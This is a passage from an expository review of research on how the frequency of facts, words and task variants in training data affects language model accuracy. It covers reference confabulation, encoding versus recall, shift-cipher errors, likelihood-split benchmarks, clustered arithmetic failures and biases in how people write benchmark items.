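Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined model size and topic frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models and model variants to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then checked the 8,913 references the models returned. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million scholarly works in the OpenAlex database, to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, with 32. Most of the models' training data are unpublished, so the researchers used the number of works as a proxy for how often a topic appears in the data.

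An automated service called SourceVerify compared each reference's title, authors, year, venue and identifier with public records. Matching details raised the reference's score and contradictory ones lowered it. The researchers then multiplied this score by a rating of how relevant the reference was to the topic to get a quality score between 0 and 1. When four people checked 288 of the references, they agreed with the service on 94.4% of ratings. In every disagreement, the service had failed to confirm a real paper. If it misses obscure papers more often, it will understate accuracy on narrow topics. Smith co-founded SourceVerify, so the other four authors ran the manual check and left out his ratings.

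The main analysis covers 16 models from four families, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. These are dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. The best fit was a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The formula gives these scores:

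| Parameters | Climate change | Rural school dropout prevention |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

On this fit, a model must be about twice as large to reach the same score on a topic with a tenth as many works. Size and topic frequency together explain 60% of the variation in quality across the 384 combinations of model and topic. Size alone explains 42%. Within single model families the figure is 74% to 94%, but those fits use only three to six models each, and a line through three points often fits well by chance.

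Differences in training account for part of the remaining 40%. Two models with the same number of parameters could differ in quality by as much as 0.23. The task itself may also matter. A model asked for ten references on climate change can choose famous papers from over a million, but the database has only 32 works on rural school dropout prevention. The narrow topic would be harder even if the model had seen each of those 32 works as often as the average climate paper.

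A second test avoids part of this problem by looking only at references that models got right. If frequent mentions make a paper easier to recall, small models should recall only the most cited papers, while larger models should also recall less cited ones. Smith and colleagues found this pattern across ten models. The median correct reference had 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that details were about one standard deviation more accurate for highly cited papers, though the benefit levelled off among the most cited.

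Very small models mostly produced templates. Of 215 references from Llama 3.2 1B, SourceVerify could verify only 22. Eight of the model's nine political science references were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. References improved steeply with model size, which fits Kalai and Vempala's suggestion that limited capacity is one cause of invented references.

### Signal and noise

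To explain the formula, Smith and colleagues treat recall as picking a signal out of noise. Suppose a model represents each fact as a direction in a space with N dimensions. If there are more facts than dimensions, some directions must overlap, which is called superposition. When the model looks up one fact, it also picks up a little of the others. Two nearly random directions typically overlap by about 1/√N, so quadrupling the number of dimensions roughly halves this interference.

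Frequent mentions strengthen a fact's signal. The model recalls the fact if the signal exceeds the interference:

signal strength > 1/√N

A larger model has more dimensions, so facts interfere less with one another and the model can recall ones with weaker signals. Because fact frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, the cutoff for recall moves gradually down the ranking from common facts to rare ones as models grow.

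The account assumes that signal strength grows as a power of a fact's frequency, the number of usable dimensions as a power of model size, and the frequency of individual facts as a power of the number of papers on their topic. The data show only the combined effect of these relationships, so nobody can check them separately. More papers on a topic also add new facts to remember, besides repeating old ones. Smith and colleagues chose the sigmoid because it keeps scores between 0 and 1, and they say their theory motivates this choice but does not derive it. A good fit is therefore weak evidence for superposition in particular.

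They also use the formula to predict that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on rural school dropout prevention, although the rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.43 on that topic and 0.90 on climate change. Yet across all 24 topics, its quality had almost no correlation with topic frequency (0.02), compared with a median of 0.55 for all the models. Its average score was 0.85, so its scores on most topics had little room to differ. One unusually narrow topic is weak evidence for how large future models must be.

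### Encoding and recall

A model that gives a wrong answer may never have stored the fact, or may have stored it but failed to produce it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these cases apart for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and collected about 4.5 million answers.

One of their examples is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test whether the model had encoded, or stored, a fact, they gave it the original Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears. The model either continued the text or answered a question placed at the end. They asked eight times in each format and counted the fact as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers in either format were right.

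To test recall, they removed the surrounding text and asked four questions, each worded differently. Two asked for the club, and two asked the reverse, for the band. The model had to get a majority of its answers right on each question. They ran these questions with and without thinking, the intermediate text that a model can write before its final answer. They did not allow thinking in the encoding test, so that a model could not work out a fact it had not stored.

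GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 25–33% without thinking and still failed on 11–12% with it. Smaller models were missing many more facts. Google's Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion.

Calderon and colleagues then compared facts from the fifth of pages with the fewest views with facts from the fifth with the most. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro, with recall measured only on facts it had encoded:

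| | Most viewed pages | Least viewed pages | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 |
| Recalled without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 |

Multiplying the two rates gives overall recall of about 84% for the popular facts and 60% for the rare ones. If the model had encoded the rare facts as often as the popular ones, but recalled encoded rare facts at the same rate as before, the rare figure would have been 63%. Differences in encoding therefore account for only about 3 of the 24 percentage points between the groups.

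Kandpal et al. and Mallen et al. interpreted low accuracy on rare facts as a failure to memorise them. That may have been right for their much weaker models, but it does not explain most of the errors that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro make on these Wikipedia facts. A developer who assumes the facts are missing might add training data or build a bigger model, when it would be better to help the model use the facts it has already memorised.

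The scoring rules make the contrast look sharper than it is. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as recalled only if it passes all four recall tests. If those four tests were independent, pass rates of 96% and 89% on each would produce overall rates of about 85% and 63%, close to those in the table. The tests surely overlap, so the true difference per question is probably larger than seven points, but it may be well below 21. Even under a more lenient rule, with questions asked only in the original direction, GPT-5 failed on 17% of the facts it had encoded.

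In models built for thinking, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most about a fifth of those they had not encoded. This suggests that thinking mostly helps a model find stored facts, since the questions required no chain of deductions. For Gemini 3 Pro, thinking raised recall by 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones, which reduced the gap between them from about 21 points to 12.5. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, also found that thinking brings out answers that were otherwise almost unreachable, but that when a model hallucinated facts while thinking, its final answer was more likely to be false.

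Changes in training can also affect recall while leaving knowledge largely intact. In an experiment in *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), extra training on a specialist subject cut a model's accuracy on open trivia questions from 65% to 44%. Its scores on two multiple-choice tests, which only required it to recognise the right answer, stayed stable or rose slightly. Those tests covered different facts, so this comparison alone cannot show that the model still knew the trivia answers it stopped giving. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports an improvement in recall. Its training method rewarded models for correct answers they already gave occasionally, and they learned to give those answers reliably. The method does not work if a model never gives the right answer.

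Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that Wikipedia covers relatively prominent facts. Developers are especially likely to include Wikipedia in training data, even its pages with few readers. The study also kept only facts that passed strict checks for a single clear answer, which excluded more than half of the candidates. The results therefore don't show whether models have encoded facts that appear only in a local court's rules or on one old web page.

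Training on a document even once has some effect on a model. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), researchers inserted documents once into the training of OLMo 2 and compared each with a similar held-back document. In 85% of 4,832 pairs, training raised the probability of the inserted document more than that of the held-back one. The average difference was only about 2% per token, which does not show that the model could answer a question about the document's contents.

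### Rare facts learned and common facts forgotten

How often a fact appears in training data only partly predicts whether a model learns it. *LMEnt* tested a one-billion-parameter model every 20,000 training steps. Between tests, the model learned about 8% of the facts that had appeared only one to ten times in that stretch of training, and forgot roughly 5% of those that had appeared more than a thousand times. It still did better overall on frequent facts. Some of the changes may be due to luck, since a fact counted as learned if the model answered one question about it correctly, and many answers, such as a person's country or religion, are easy to guess.

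Continued training does not reliably make a model retain new facts. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) trained three existing models on updated Wikipedia pages about 100 people and places, and tested the models after each epoch (a full pass through the text). The models kept getting better at predicting the text, but their ability to answer questions about it rose and fell. When the researchers trained the smallest model for 100 epochs, its recall peaked between the third and fifth epochs and then collapsed.

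An entity counted as learned once the model scored at least 60% on ten questions about it. By that measure, models repeatedly learned and forgot common entities but barely learned rare ones. OLMo's average scores improved more evenly, with gains at its best point of 9 percentage points on rare entities and 7 on common ones. Because it had started at 33% on rare entities and 49% on common ones, a similar gain took fewer rare entities past the 60% line. Giving OLMo the correct page with each question raised its score on rare entities to 61%, compared with 42% after the best training run.

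A model may also recall a fact about a subject under one name and miss it under another. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models on questions that differed only in the name they used for the subject. Pythia-12B, for instance, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. It also got a footballer's sport wrong under his full name, José García Castro, but right under his nickname, Pepillo II. Changes in punctuation or accents seldom mattered, while abbreviations caused many more errors.

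Nishida and colleagues also counted how often each person or thing appeared in the training data under any name, and how often it appeared under the name used in the question. When the question used the standard name, the total count predicted accuracy even after they controlled for the count of that name, but the count of that name did not predict accuracy after they controlled for the total. For alternative names, both counts usually helped predict accuracy. The models therefore seem to apply some, but not all, of what they learn under one name to the others. A test that uses only standard names will miss some facts that a model gets right under the standard name but wrong under another.

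### Separating frequency from everything that goes with it

Most of these studies compare facts that differ in more than frequency. For example, an obscure person is more likely to share a name with somebody better known, and a model that answers about the wrong person may have interpreted an ambiguous question reasonably. Nishida and colleagues removed subjects that share their standard name with another entry in Wikidata, and Calderon and colleagues removed questions with several possible answers. These exclusions make a low score easier to interpret, but they also remove a difficulty that users face when they ask about obscure people.

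Using page views as a substitute for training counts adds another uncertainty. Page views worked well enough for broad comparisons in PopQA, but Mozafari and colleagues found that they barely track training frequency among the least-mentioned entities. The "rare" group in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* may therefore include some facts that appear often in training data but attract few readers, which would tend to shrink the measured gaps. In *LMEnt*, the number of passages that mention both subject and answer predicted accuracy better than page views did.

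Researchers can avoid both problems by changing the training data. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Models trained on ordinary text first tended to pick the country they had seen more often, here France. They then favoured whichever country came first or last in the question, and learned to compare areas only after that. When the researchers selected text so that all countries appeared about equally often, the early preference for common names was much weaker and the models learned the correct comparison sooner.

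In this experiment, the frequency of names caused the bias, and some of the bias remained late in training on ordinary text. The models had only 163 million parameters and needed artificial examples to learn the task. But the stages came in the same order in OLMo 2 models that had up to 32 billion parameters and were trained without artificial examples. Some stages were missing for some tasks.

Controlled training also shows that the number of appearances needed to learn a fact varies between models. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) examines training that stores numbers with 4 bits instead of 16 to save money and energy. Depending on the 4-bit format, models trained this way needed about 1.3 or 1.6 times as many exposures to recall facts as well as models trained with 16 bits.

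Nearly all of this evidence concerns short factual questions that a model must answer from memory. The effect of frequency may be much weaker when the user supplies the information. *MemoReason* (2026) tested OLMo-3-7B-Think on questions about 100 documents, using either the real names or fictitious replacements. If familiarity with the names helped, replacing them should have hurt performance most in documents whose names are common in the training data. It found no clear relationship (a correlation of −0.10, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.03). An average count of names is a crude measure of what a model remembers about a document, so a small effect could still exist. Counting is even harder for behavior, such as following an unusual instruction, because there is no pair of names to search for in the training data.

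## Experiments that vary how likely the content is while the task stays the same

A request to decode a message or reverse a list contains everything the answer depends on, so the model doesn't have to recall a rare fact. Researchers can therefore keep the task the same and change only how likely the content is. When the content is unlikely, models lose most of their accuracy in some of these experiments and almost none in others. The loss tends to be large when a more common answer is close to the right one.

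### How a common answer displaces the right one

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, explain the effect with shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13, called rot-13 and often used on web forums to hide spoilers, turns "owl" into "bjy" and "own" into "bja". Every coded message has exactly one correct decoding, so it shouldn't matter whether the decoded words are common.

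Bayes' rule shows why it can matter to a program that predicts text. The probability of an output, given an input, is proportional to a product of two terms:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The evidence, P(input | output), measures how well the coded text fits a proposed decoding. The prior, P(output), is the probability of the decoded text on its own. If a model had learned the cipher perfectly, the evidence would be zero for every decoding except the right one, and the prior would make no difference. A model that has learned the cipher only approximately gives near misses some probability too, so the prior affects which decoding it chooses.

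One test sentence was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" Suppose a model gives the code "bjy" a probability of 0.95 if the word is "owl" and 0.01 if it is "own", and that "own" is 10,000 times as likely as "owl" after "a bridge of their". Multiplying the evidence by the prior gives 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 for "own" and 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 for "owl", so the odds favor the wrong word by about 105 to 1. If the model had learned the cipher well enough to lower the 0.01 to one in a million, the odds would favor "owl" by 95 to 1.

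The numbers are only illustrative, but OpenAI's GPT-4 did write "own". It also changed "otters" to "others" and "a very beige responsibility" to "a very big responsibility". McCoy and colleagues argue only that a model's errors should follow the pattern that working out the evidence and the prior separately would produce. They don't assume that the model actually does this.

To measure the effect, they took 100 ordinary sentences from an online news service. They made an odd version of each by replacing some words with unlikely ones of the same length, then shuffled that version to make a scrambled one. For example, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" All three versions are decoded the same way, and their coded texts were about equally improbable, so only the answers differed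 in likelihood.

These are GPT-4's results on five tasks:

| Task | Accuracy with likely answers | Accuracy with unlikely answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Put a reversed list of words back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Translate Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Spell out a word from the first letters of other words | 76% | 67% |

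In the first four rows, the unlikely answers are scrambled sentences, which few people would ask for. But accuracy also fell on the odd sentences, which are grammatical. GPT-4 decoded "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users" as "Sorry, Annabeth writes to our Prophetic Users". A user who asks a model to copy or convert a document with unusual names risks similar errors. Replacing unlikely text can be helpful when that text is a typing error.

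The same pattern appears in counting. Across lists of 1 to 100 items, GPT-4's accuracy tracked the correct number's frequency in web text more closely than the list's length. For example, it correctly counted 30 letters in one list but also answered 30 for a list of 29.

If the argument is right, the effect should be weaker when the input is unlikely but the answer isn't competing with a common phrase. This applies to encoding a sentence into rot-13, because the correct output looks like gibberish for any sentence. GPT-4 encoded 21% of likely sentences correctly and 11% of unlikely ones, while the older GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference. The remaining effect may be due to the coded forms of common words appearing more often in the training data.

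### Errors in the prior itself

In the "owl" example, the prior could be perfectly accurate and still produce the wrong answer, since "own" really is the likelier word. The experiments with artificial languages by LeBrun and colleagues suggest that a model's prior is also too low for rare sentences. They measured the error on each sentence x as

error(x) = log p_model(x) − log p_true(x)

so a negative error means that the model underrates the sentence. After about five passes through a million training sentences, one model matched the true probabilities of those sentences almost exactly, whether they were rare or common. The shortfall remained only on sentences it had not seen. Training on a fresh supply of 30 million sentences reduced it at first, but the improvement then levelled off.

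The missing probability went to ill-formed strings, not to common sentences. LeBrun and colleagues damaged the test sentences step by step by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. The model's probability estimates were about right after a few changes and too high after more.

If a model assigns the "owl" sentence a tenth of its correct probability and the "own" sentence its correct probability, the odds in favour of "own" are ten times what they should be. This error would add to the effect reported in *Embers of Autoregression*, though nobody has measured by how much in GPT-4. The artificial languages came from a model of the same general type as some of the models trained on them, which probably made the languages easier to learn than English. Errors were also larger in languages whose next words were more predictable.

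### Rare versions of common tasks

A task can be common or rare regardless of its answer. McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ordinary sentences encoded with each of the 25 possible shift ciphers. It decoded 82% correctly with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and about half with a shift of 13. On every other shift it scored below 3%, including 2% with a shift of 2. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are also by far the most common in C4, the web corpus they searched. Difficulty can't explain the result, because counting back two letters is no harder than counting back three. Accuracy doesn't follow frequency exactly, since GPT-4 did worse with a shift of 13, the most common in C4, than with shifts of 1 and 3.

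With the rarer shifts, GPT-4 sometimes replaced a message with a famous line. It decoded one sentence about a university professor, encoded with a shift of 10, as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". This fits the argument from Bayes' rule. The less a model has learned about a cipher, the weaker its evidence is and the more its answer depends on what people often write.

Other tasks gave similar results:

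- **Pig Latin.** This children's code moves the opening consonants of each word to the end and adds "-ay". GPT-4 translated 39% of sentences into it correctly, but only 13% into an invented version that adds "-uv".
- **Acronyms.** It joined the first letters of a list of words correctly 76% of the time and the second letters 3% of the time.
- **Arithmetic.** It got 33% right when multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. It got none right when multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.
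- **Sorting.** It sorted 80% of word lists into alphabetical order and 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which web text mentions about 150 times less often. With numbers, where ascending and descending order are mentioned about equally often, it scored 82% and 80%.

Some of these pairs are less convincing than others because the rare version may be a somewhat harder task. Most people would also be slower at sorting words in reverse alphabetical order or picking out their second letters. That objection does not apply to the invented Pig Latin, which differs from the real one by two letters.

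McCoy and colleagues claim only that unlikely cases are harder for language models, not that models can't handle them. They mostly asked for an answer without telling the model to work step by step, although they knew that step-by-step work could raise accuracy substantially. Their figures therefore show the direction of the effect in 2023 rather than the best that GPT-4 could do.

### Models trained to reason

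OpenAI trained o1 to work through a problem in writing before it answers. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports results from some of the same tests on a preview version from September 2024. The preview did much better than GPT-4, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

For o1, the gap between common and rare versions of a task mostly disappeared. It scored 100% on first-letter acronyms and 99.9% on second-letter ones. Scores that close to the maximum could hide a remaining difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. On ciphers with unlikely answers, it was better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12.

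OpenAI hid o1's reasoning text from users but reported its length in tokens, which gave another measure of difficulty. On all four tasks that varied the likelihood of the answer, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely. It also used far more for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, despite nearly identical accuracy. A test that records only whether the answer is right would not detect this extra reasoning, which makes answers slower and more expensive for the user.

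Models have improved so much since September 2024 that o1's 47% is a poor guide to how often current models get a cipher wrong. A model can also avoid the problem by writing and running a short program that shifts the letters, which works equally well on any message. McCoy and colleagues suggest this kind of remedy, but it works only for tasks that a program can do entirely.

Logic puzzles provide newer evidence on unusual versions of tasks. In *HardcoreLogic*, Liang, Wan and colleagues (2025) modified ten kinds of puzzle, including Sudoku and Minesweeper, to produce 5,250 uncommon ones. They tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. All did worse on the modified puzzles than on the 1,389 originals, though models with stronger reasoning generally lost a smaller proportion of their score.

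This overall drop does not measure an effect of rarity, because Liang and colleagues changed the puzzles in three ways. Some have more empty cells or vaguer clues and so require more reasoning. Others have uncommon rules or formats, such as a Sudoku with letters in place of digits or with irregular regions. The rest have no solution, and models often gave a plainly wrong answer instead of recognising this. Added complexity was the main source of difficulty. Part of its effect may come from the test's limit of 32,768 tokens, since larger puzzles need longer reasoning and a model that did not finish got no credit.

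The uncommon rules usually made a puzzle harder. Liang and colleagues ran a conventional solver, a program that searches systematically for solutions, and it typically had to do more work under these rules. The exception was a version of Minesweeper in which each number counts clusters of adjacent mines instead of single mines. It needed less searching than the original, yet models did worse on it.

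That is the best evidence in *HardcoreLogic* for an effect of unfamiliar rules alone, but counting clusters is also harder than counting mines, because a model has to track which mines touch one another. The amount of searching doesn't measure this added difficulty. A Sudoku with letters would be a cleaner test, since it has the same logic as one with digits.

### Rare items in existing datasets

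Rare items in ordinary test sets also tend to be harder. Godbole and Jia re-split three existing datasets to see how models performed on the less likely items. They used GPT-2 to score the probability of each item's text, put the least likely items in the test set and left the rest for training. They call this a Likelihood Split. For comparison, they also split each dataset at random.

The tasks were turning questions into database queries (SPIDER), judging whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI), and answering yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ). The table shows the increases in error that they highlight and the model that produced each one.

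| Dataset and model | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, Likelihood Split | Increase in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIDER, T5-base | 78.6% | 66.0% | 59% |
| SNLI, ELECTRA-large | 91.0% | 82.6% | 93% |
| BoolQ, RoBERTa-large | 84.4% | 79.3% | 33% |

The choice of model matters. On BoolQ, ELECTRA-large's error rate rose by only 20%.

Re-sorting also changes the training set. A model trains on some of the rarest items under a random split, but on almost none of them under a Likelihood Split. The increase in error therefore reflects both the difficulty of rare items and the lack of training on them, and is weak evidence about a model trained on a broad mixture of text.

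Godbole and Jia also reversed the split, training on the unlikely items and testing on the likely ones, to check whether any mismatch between training and test would lower accuracy as much. Accuracy rose to 83.9% on SPIDER and 96.7% on SNLI, both above the random split, and was almost unchanged on BoolQ. So a mismatch alone does not cause the drop. But the likely items are also the easier ones, so this check cannot separate the effect of rarity from that of difficulty.

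A text's likelihood falls as it gets longer, so the test sets in Godbole and Jia's Likelihood Splits contain many long items. When they instead selected the least likely items within each length, the performance drop on SPIDER shrank from 12.6 percentage points to 7.3. On the other two datasets, controlling for length made the test slightly harder for ELECTRA-large.

They also looked at how complicated the database queries were. In one version of the split, 25% of the queries were in the hardest category, compared with 16% in a random split. T5-base's accuracy fell from 80.6% to 64.8%. If it had kept its usual accuracy within each category, it would have scored 77.2%, so the larger share of complicated queries explains only about a fifth of the drop. T5-base did worse even on the easy queries.

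People also found the unlikely items harder. On SNLI, human accuracy fell from 88.7% to 83.6%, so the human error rate rose by about 45%, roughly half the increase for ELECTRA-large. Some of the unlikely items are probably ambiguous or mislabelled, and a model that disagrees with the official answer to one of those has not necessarily made a mistake.

### Rare words in familiar grammar

Rare words barely affect some abilities. In *Large Language Models Are Robust to Low-Frequency Words in Grammatical Evaluation*, White and Arase (2026) tested whether models could still tell good grammar from bad when the words were rare. They started with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence has a grammatical error. A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

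They then replaced nouns, verbs and adjectives with others of a chosen frequency and kept the error the same. For example, the pair "Irene hired that man" and "Irene hired those man" became "Irene revitalized that procurator" and "Irene revitalized those procurator". The most common replacements occur between about 4,000 and 100,000 times per billion words of English, and the rarest between 16 and 100 times.

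The open model Llama 3.1 8B got 72.5% of the pairs right with common replacements and 70.8% with the rarest. The probability it gave to the sentences fell sharply, but its preference for the correct one hardly changed. Three other open models, with one to seven billion parameters, lost 0.4 to 2.2 percentage points. The effect varied with the kind of grammar tested. Accuracy on matching words such as "that" and "those" to their nouns fell by an average of 3.6 points, while accuracy on one construction rose by 2.8.

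Replacing the words at all lowered scores much more than choosing rare replacements over common ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 79.7% on the original BLiMP sentences, about seven points higher than with common replacements. The replacements often produce strange sentences even when each word is common, so an unlikely combination of words may matter more than an unlikely word. White and Arase caution that the replacements also change a sentence's style and plausibility, so the seven-point drop has no single clear cause.

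The scoring method helps explain why rare words did so little harm. Both sentences in a pair contain the same rare words, which lower both probabilities by similar amounts, so their effects largely cancel out. In the cipher test, the model had to choose the rare word over a common one. A model could pass the grammar test with "procurator" and still replace it with "prosecutor" when decoding or copying a text.

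"Rare" also meant something different here than in a study of very small training sets. A word that occurs 16 times per billion appears about 16,000 times in a trillion words, and large models train on trillions. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models trained on only 10 million or 100 million words, and some of the test words appeared just once in the training data. From frequent to rare words, average accuracy fell by about 21 percentage points for the models trained on 10 million words and about 16 points for those trained on 100 million.

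For the models trained on 10 million words, the drop was 32 points on tests of word meaning, such as whether a cat or a boat is sleeping on a mat, and 13 points on tests of grammatical agreement. The grammar of a rare word may be easier to learn because a model can apply rules from other words, whereas it has to learn the word's meaning from the few sentences that contain it. Giving the models extra text containing the rare word improved their scores on meaning but not on grammar.

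Algayres and colleagues also found that models trained on 100 million words did better on rare words than models of the same size trained on 10 million, even when a word had appeared equally often in both training sets. What a model learns from other text evidently helps it make use of a few examples, so how many appearances are too few depends on the rest of the training data.

### Clusters of failures among equally common inputs

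Failures also clustered in the arithmetic tests by Kim and colleagues, where every variant of a problem was equally common. The tests covered nine problems and three models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gpt-oss-20b on its low reasoning setting, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each model answered a variant several times, and Kim and colleagues counted a failure if the most common answer was wrong or tied.

In the most striking cases, a single value accounted for more than 80% of a model's failures on a problem. The table compares this percentage with the percentage of variants that contained the value.

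| Model | Problem | Value | Share of variants | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Sugar and water for coffee | 1 cup of water in the ratio | 7% | 86% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Juggler's golf balls | 2/7 of the balls are blue | 3% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Fruit harvest | 35 units of land | 11% | 81% |

On these figures, gpt-oss-20b was more than 100 times as likely to fail on a variant with 2/7 as on one without it. It repeatedly calculated two-sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. Yet its overall failure rate on the problem was below 0.15%, so it got more than 95% of the variants with 2/7 right. A tester who tried one of them would probably get a correct answer.

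Taking the majority of more answers made the clusters sharper, because it removed occasional slips and left the errors that a model makes consistently. With enough answers, nearly all of Gemini's remaining failures on the fruit problem involved multiplying 35 by 43, one of 540 possible pairs of numbers.

The values behind the clusters could still be rare in the training data, and Kim and colleagues did not use training data counts to explain the clusters. Rarity seems unlikely to explain 2/7, since gpt-oss-20b handled other fractions well, including other sevenths. In the coffee problem, the trigger was, if anything, too familiar. When the ratio included one cup of water, Qwen often added an unnecessary conversion between cups and teaspoons. This resembles the cipher errors, in which a common pattern displaced the right answer.

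Failures did not always cluster. Gemini failed on 2.6% of the variants of a problem about popcorn, and those failures were spread over many values. Kim and colleagues found no failures in the initial 100,000 variants for nine of the 27 combinations of model and problem, so they had to leave those combinations out of the analysis of clusters. The evidence therefore comes from the cases where models failed most. All three models were also fairly small, so failures may be distributed differently in larger and more reliable ones.

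The tests also revealed differences between the models that an ordinary benchmark would miss. On a problem about fish attached to a dolphin, all three models were more than 99.9% accurate when the majority answer from 16 attempts was used. Their failure rates were 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini and 0.061% for Qwen. Qwen failed about 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss-20b, which would mean about 610 failures in a million uses compared with 250.

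Such small rates take fewer runs to measure when failures cluster. Kim and colleagues used importance sampling, which tests failure-prone values more often and then corrects the estimate for the oversampling. For Gemini on the fruit problem, this needed up to 156 times fewer runs than equal sampling for the same precision. The largest reductions for Qwen and gpt-oss-20b were about 17-fold and sevenfold, respectively. Gemini's failures on the popcorn problem were widely spread, so importance sampling needed almost as many runs as equal sampling.

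## How people write tests, and what finished benchmarks leave out

Test authors write some items themselves, pay other people to write many more, and take the rest from existing material such as exams, web pages and software projects. Researchers often assume that these methods favour common content over rare content, but studies of how people write items support that assumption only indirectly. Comparisons of finished benchmarks with languages, jobs and logs of real use provide better evidence of gaps, though much of the missing content they find is common.

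### What comes to mind first

Somebody who has to write 100 history questions will probably think of Napoleon long before a former mayor of Cochabamba. One possible explanation is the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, demonstrated it with recordings of 39 names. Each recording had 19 very famous people of one sex, such as Richard Nixon or Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous people of the other, such as William Fulbright or Lana Turner. Of the 99 listeners who judged which sex appeared more often, 80 wrongly chose the one with the more famous names.

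Another 86 listeners wrote down all the names they could remember. On average they recalled 12.3 of the famous names and 8.4 of the others, so famous people made up 49% of the recording but 59% of the names recalled. This task is closer to writing a test than judging frequencies is. The shift of ten percentage points is modest, but the listeners had just heard every name. Test authors rely on what they have picked up over the years and can't write about a village or a disease they have never heard of. The heuristic may also mislead an author who checks a finished test for gaps, since the missing items are the ones that don't come to mind.

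Psychologists disagree about how much the availability heuristic explains. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known experiment, 105 of 152 people thought that most of the letters K, L, N, R and V occur more often as the first letter of a word than as the third, though all five are more common as the third. A 2016 replication with about 2,900 participants found the same preference for the first position, according to FORRT's *Availability*, in an online catalogue of replications. But Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, point out that 12 of the 20 consonants in English are more common in first position, so these five are exceptions. When they asked German speakers about a wider range of letters, the estimates roughly followed the true order.

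Their study nevertheless supports the part of the argument that matters for writing tests. They gave 131 students ten seconds at a time to write words with a particular letter in first or second position. When C is one of the first two letters of a word in German text, it comes first only about 10% of the time, but the students typically wrote as many words with C first as with C second. So people may have a fair sense of what is common and still write an unrepresentative set of examples from memory. But none of these experiments involved test questions.

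### Shortcuts in crowdsourced datasets

In the late 2010s, researchers built many language datasets by crowdsourcing, or paying many non-specialists online to write or label test items. Workers paid a fixed amount per item have a reason to find a pattern that works and reuse it.

To build SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, workers each read the caption of a photograph and wrote three sentences: one that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the workers' sentences without the captions. Nobody can tell whether a sentence follows from a caption they haven't read, so the classifier should have been right about a third of the time. It was right 67% of the time on SNLI and 53% on MultiNLI,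 a later dataset with more varied text.

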